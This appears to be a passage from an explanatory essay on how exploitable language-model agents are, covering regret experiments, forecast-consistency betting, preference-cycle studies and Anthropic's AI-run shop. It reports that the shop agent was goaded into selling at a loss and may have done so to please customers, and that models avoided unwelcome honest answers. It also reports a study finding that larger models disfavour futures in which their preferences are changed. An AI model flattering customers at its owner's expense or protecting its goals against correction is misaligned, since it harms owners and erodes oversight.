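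In most cases average regret fell as the rounds went on, and GPT-4 did better than Hedge in some short runs. In the longest runs, which had 500 rounds, GPT-4o saw only each action's total loss so far. When the losses came from a fixed random process, its total regret grew roughly as the 0.85 power of the number of rounds, compared with the 0.6 power for a version of Hedge. At those rates, playing ten times as long would cut average regret by about 29% for GPT-4o and 60% for Hedge. The results were similar when several models played repeated games against one another, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

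A very simple opponent defeated GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, it assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. If the model put 80% on one action every round, it would lose 8 a round on average. The two losses always add up to 10, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average, and the model's regret would be at least 3 a round. Over 20 repetitions, Park and colleagues could not rule out that the regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The Hedge algorithm would have kept its average regret close to zero against the same opponent.

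The models that did well may be open to another kind of loss. Their explanations of their own choices tended to describe comparing the sums or averages of past costs and then randomising. Braverman and colleagues' seller exploits learners that track totals in this way by giving goods away at first. Park and colleagues' tests mainly measured external regret, which does not detect such losses.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

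Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit it would guarantee to a bettor. They treat a model's probabilities as the opening prices of Hanson's market maker with b = 1, and calculate the most that someone could be certain of winning by trading against them. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit in dollars is

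$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives 50% to rain and 60% to no rain. The bettor sells tickets on both until their prices fall to about 45 cents for rain and 55 cents for no rain. If it rains, the bettor loses 10.6 cents on the first market and gains 11.7 on the second. If it stays dry, the bettor gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second. The profit is about 1 cent either way. The agent that gave 60% to both would lose about 4 cents. This is less than the 20 cents it lost to the bookie because the market maker's prices move against the bettor with each trade.

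Paleka and colleagues counted any guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent as a failure. They tested eight models from 2024 on ten kinds of logical check, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite when the questions came from prediction markets, and 52% when they came from news articles. It failed more than half of the checks that asked the same question in different words.

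The model answered each question separately, so some of these failures must reflect ordinary variation between answers, though the bettor can still profit from that variation.

Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers as the bettor would. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks, including the one on opposites.

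We also can't tell from these results how well calibrated the models were, because Paleka and colleagues scored accuracy by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. That score depends both on calibration and on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones.

### Do preferences become more coherent with capability?

On the most common measure, the largest language models have mostly coherent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then checked how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Among the largest models the rate was below 1%, and their choices fit a utility function better than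 those of small models did.

These were answers to hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, that had to carry out the task they chose. A model might pick one of two questions and answer it, or pick one of two professional tasks and start work. More capable models again showed fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study of real choices by Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate coherence.

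A low rate of preference cycles gives little protection against someone looking for one. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million triples, so even if only 0.1% of them are cyclic, there are about 20,000 cycles. An exploiter with access to the model can ask it about all 124,750 pairs in advance and choose the most profitable cycle.

The prompts in *Utility Engineering* allowed only two answers, A or B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the more decisive choices of larger models as a sign that these models' preferences are becoming complete. But a model with gaps in its preferences would also have to pick one, so the answers don't rule out gaps.

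More sensitive tests find more inconsistency in models' choices. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the condition by more than chance allows, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

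This is consistent with the finding about cycles, because a model that picked A over C 75% of the time in the example above would violate the condition without having a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several individually coherent rankings, much as a company board can have cyclic preferences when none of its members does. In many cases a mixture predicted new choices better than a single ranking. But some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer, and OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five. The rankings may therefore partly reflect patchy knowledge. The method was also less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

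If each answer draws on a ranking picked at random, a trader can profit from a model without a preference cycle. Suppose half of the model's answers rank A above B and half rank B above A, both strongly enough to pay $1 for the preferred item. The trader repeatedly offers the model the item it doesn't hold in exchange for the one it holds plus $1. The model accepts about half the offers, so 100 offers earn the trader about $50. This assumes that earlier trades don't affect the model's answers, and none of these experiments tested a model on such a series of trades.

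Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that models' rankings were orderly but the strengths of their preferences were unstable. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, described only by expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86 for transitivity and the other 11 scored at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. All 12 scored 1 for preferring a portfolio that was better on both measures.

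Adding a third portfolio that nobody should want often changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The test concerns a condition on menus of options, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster point out that the effect matters only when the model is nearly indifferent. A seller who controls the menu could add such a decoy to tip a close decision. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so they might do better in normal use.

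Prices provide a stricter test than rankings. If someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked models' judgments of what a person would pay in such cases and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. An agent that relied on these judgments might pay $15 for the exchange. A trader could then sell it the second lamp for $20, charge $15 to exchange it for the first, and buy the first back for $30, making $5.

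### Does a coherent ranking guide behaviour?

A money pump works only if the agent gives something up for what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models put effort into getting the outcomes they prefer. They first reproduced the earlier finding in seven models, whose choices between outcomes were orderly enough that a fitted utility function predicted 94.4% of new ones. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

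Other models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcome. The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. These judges could detect differences in effort, since telling a model to try hard raised its share of wins to 76.8%.

So a model may rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without working harder for those it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman tested effort rather than trades, so the same model might still pay a fee to trade when asked directly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices with uncertain outcomes predict its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states.

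The fall in preference cycles fits Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's prediction that capable systems will look coherent to weaker observers. But no one exploited these models and forced them to improve, and none of them rewrote itself to remove a weakness. Mazeika and colleagues think overlapping training data explains why larger models have similar values, which is a different process from pressure to avoid losses.

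*Utility Engineering* also reports that larger models tended to give lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Omohundro would expect of a system that protects its goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean present models resist changes to their values. Given Zhou and Ackerman's findings, it is unclear whether such a ranking would affect what a model does when someone tries to correct it.

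### How trading agents have lost money

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money and that employees goaded the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

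The employees talked the agent into selling below cost, which took almost no computation and no money pump. Incoherent preferences don't explain this loss well. If the agent believed something false about its customers or its costs, a fully coherent agent with the same beliefs would have made the same sales. If it knew a sale was bad and agreed anyway to please a customer, it may have got what it preferred, like the traveller who paid to fly to Paris and back, and the loss fell on the shop's owner. There is some evidence that other models also wish to please. All 20 models in the study by Wang and colleagues tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

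In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and gave the AI shopkeeper an AI manager called Seymour Cash. According to the technology news site The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop started to make money. Since the models and the organisation changed together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models' greater capability. The project was also a demonstration, and the customers who goaded the agent in the first phase were partly playing, so it is weak evidence of how often a real shop would meet such customers.

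Someone negotiating with an agent can also gain by choosing the language. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six leading models how much money they would accept for an inconvenience, such as lost time. With few exceptions, the amount was higher when the question was in a language other than English, sometimes by a factor of up to 100. A company compensating such an agent's owner could therefore pay less by negotiating in English. An agent that set the same price in every language would be safe from this, so here the weakness does come from inconsistent preferences.

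Larger experiments could show whether agents lose more often to false claims or to cycles of trades. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, has AI agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay one another. It measures how much both sides gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. An exploiter in such a market can try false claims as easily as cycles of trades, and the standards that assume correct information don't protect against false claims.

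### Can a model with fixed weights have a guarantee?

A deployed language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The model may still be able to learn in the sense of the no-regret theorems. Hedge is also a fixed program, and only its record of past payoffs changes. A language model can keep a similar record in its context, the text it reads before each answer.

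An agent that keeps no record of past rounds cannot guarantee low regret. Suppose it chooses between two actions and starts every round afresh, so its probabilities never change. It takes one of the actions at least half the time. If that action always yields a reward of 0 and the other always yields 1, the agent's expected regret is at least half the number of rounds, however capable it is. A sales agent that begins a new conversation with each customer and keeps no notes is in this position, so a trick that works on it once will keep working.

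A model that has a record may still use it incorrectly. Park and colleagues took a step towards proving that a model uses its record correctly. They devised a training method that penalises regret directly, and showed that for a very simple network it can lead to a known no-regret algorithm. Networks trained this way also kept their regret low against the opponent that had beaten GPT-4. There is no such proof for a large commercial model, and good results over 500 rounds don't rule out an opponent that would defeat it.

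Owners can get a guarantee more easily by putting a small program around the model. For each sale that the model wants to make, the program could use Hedge to decide between two rules, "do as the model says" and "refuse". If the shop can gain or lose at most $10 on any sale, the bound for 10,000 sales is

$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{2} \ln 2} \approx 1{,}177$$

dollars, or about 12 cents a sale. On average, the shop would end up at most that much worse off than if it had refused every offer, whatever the customers said to the model. It could still miss most of the profit a better shopkeeper would have made. The program also has to know the true cost of each item, because a customer who can falsify the accounts can get around it. For tungsten cubes, a rule in the till that blocks any sale below cost would work from the first day.
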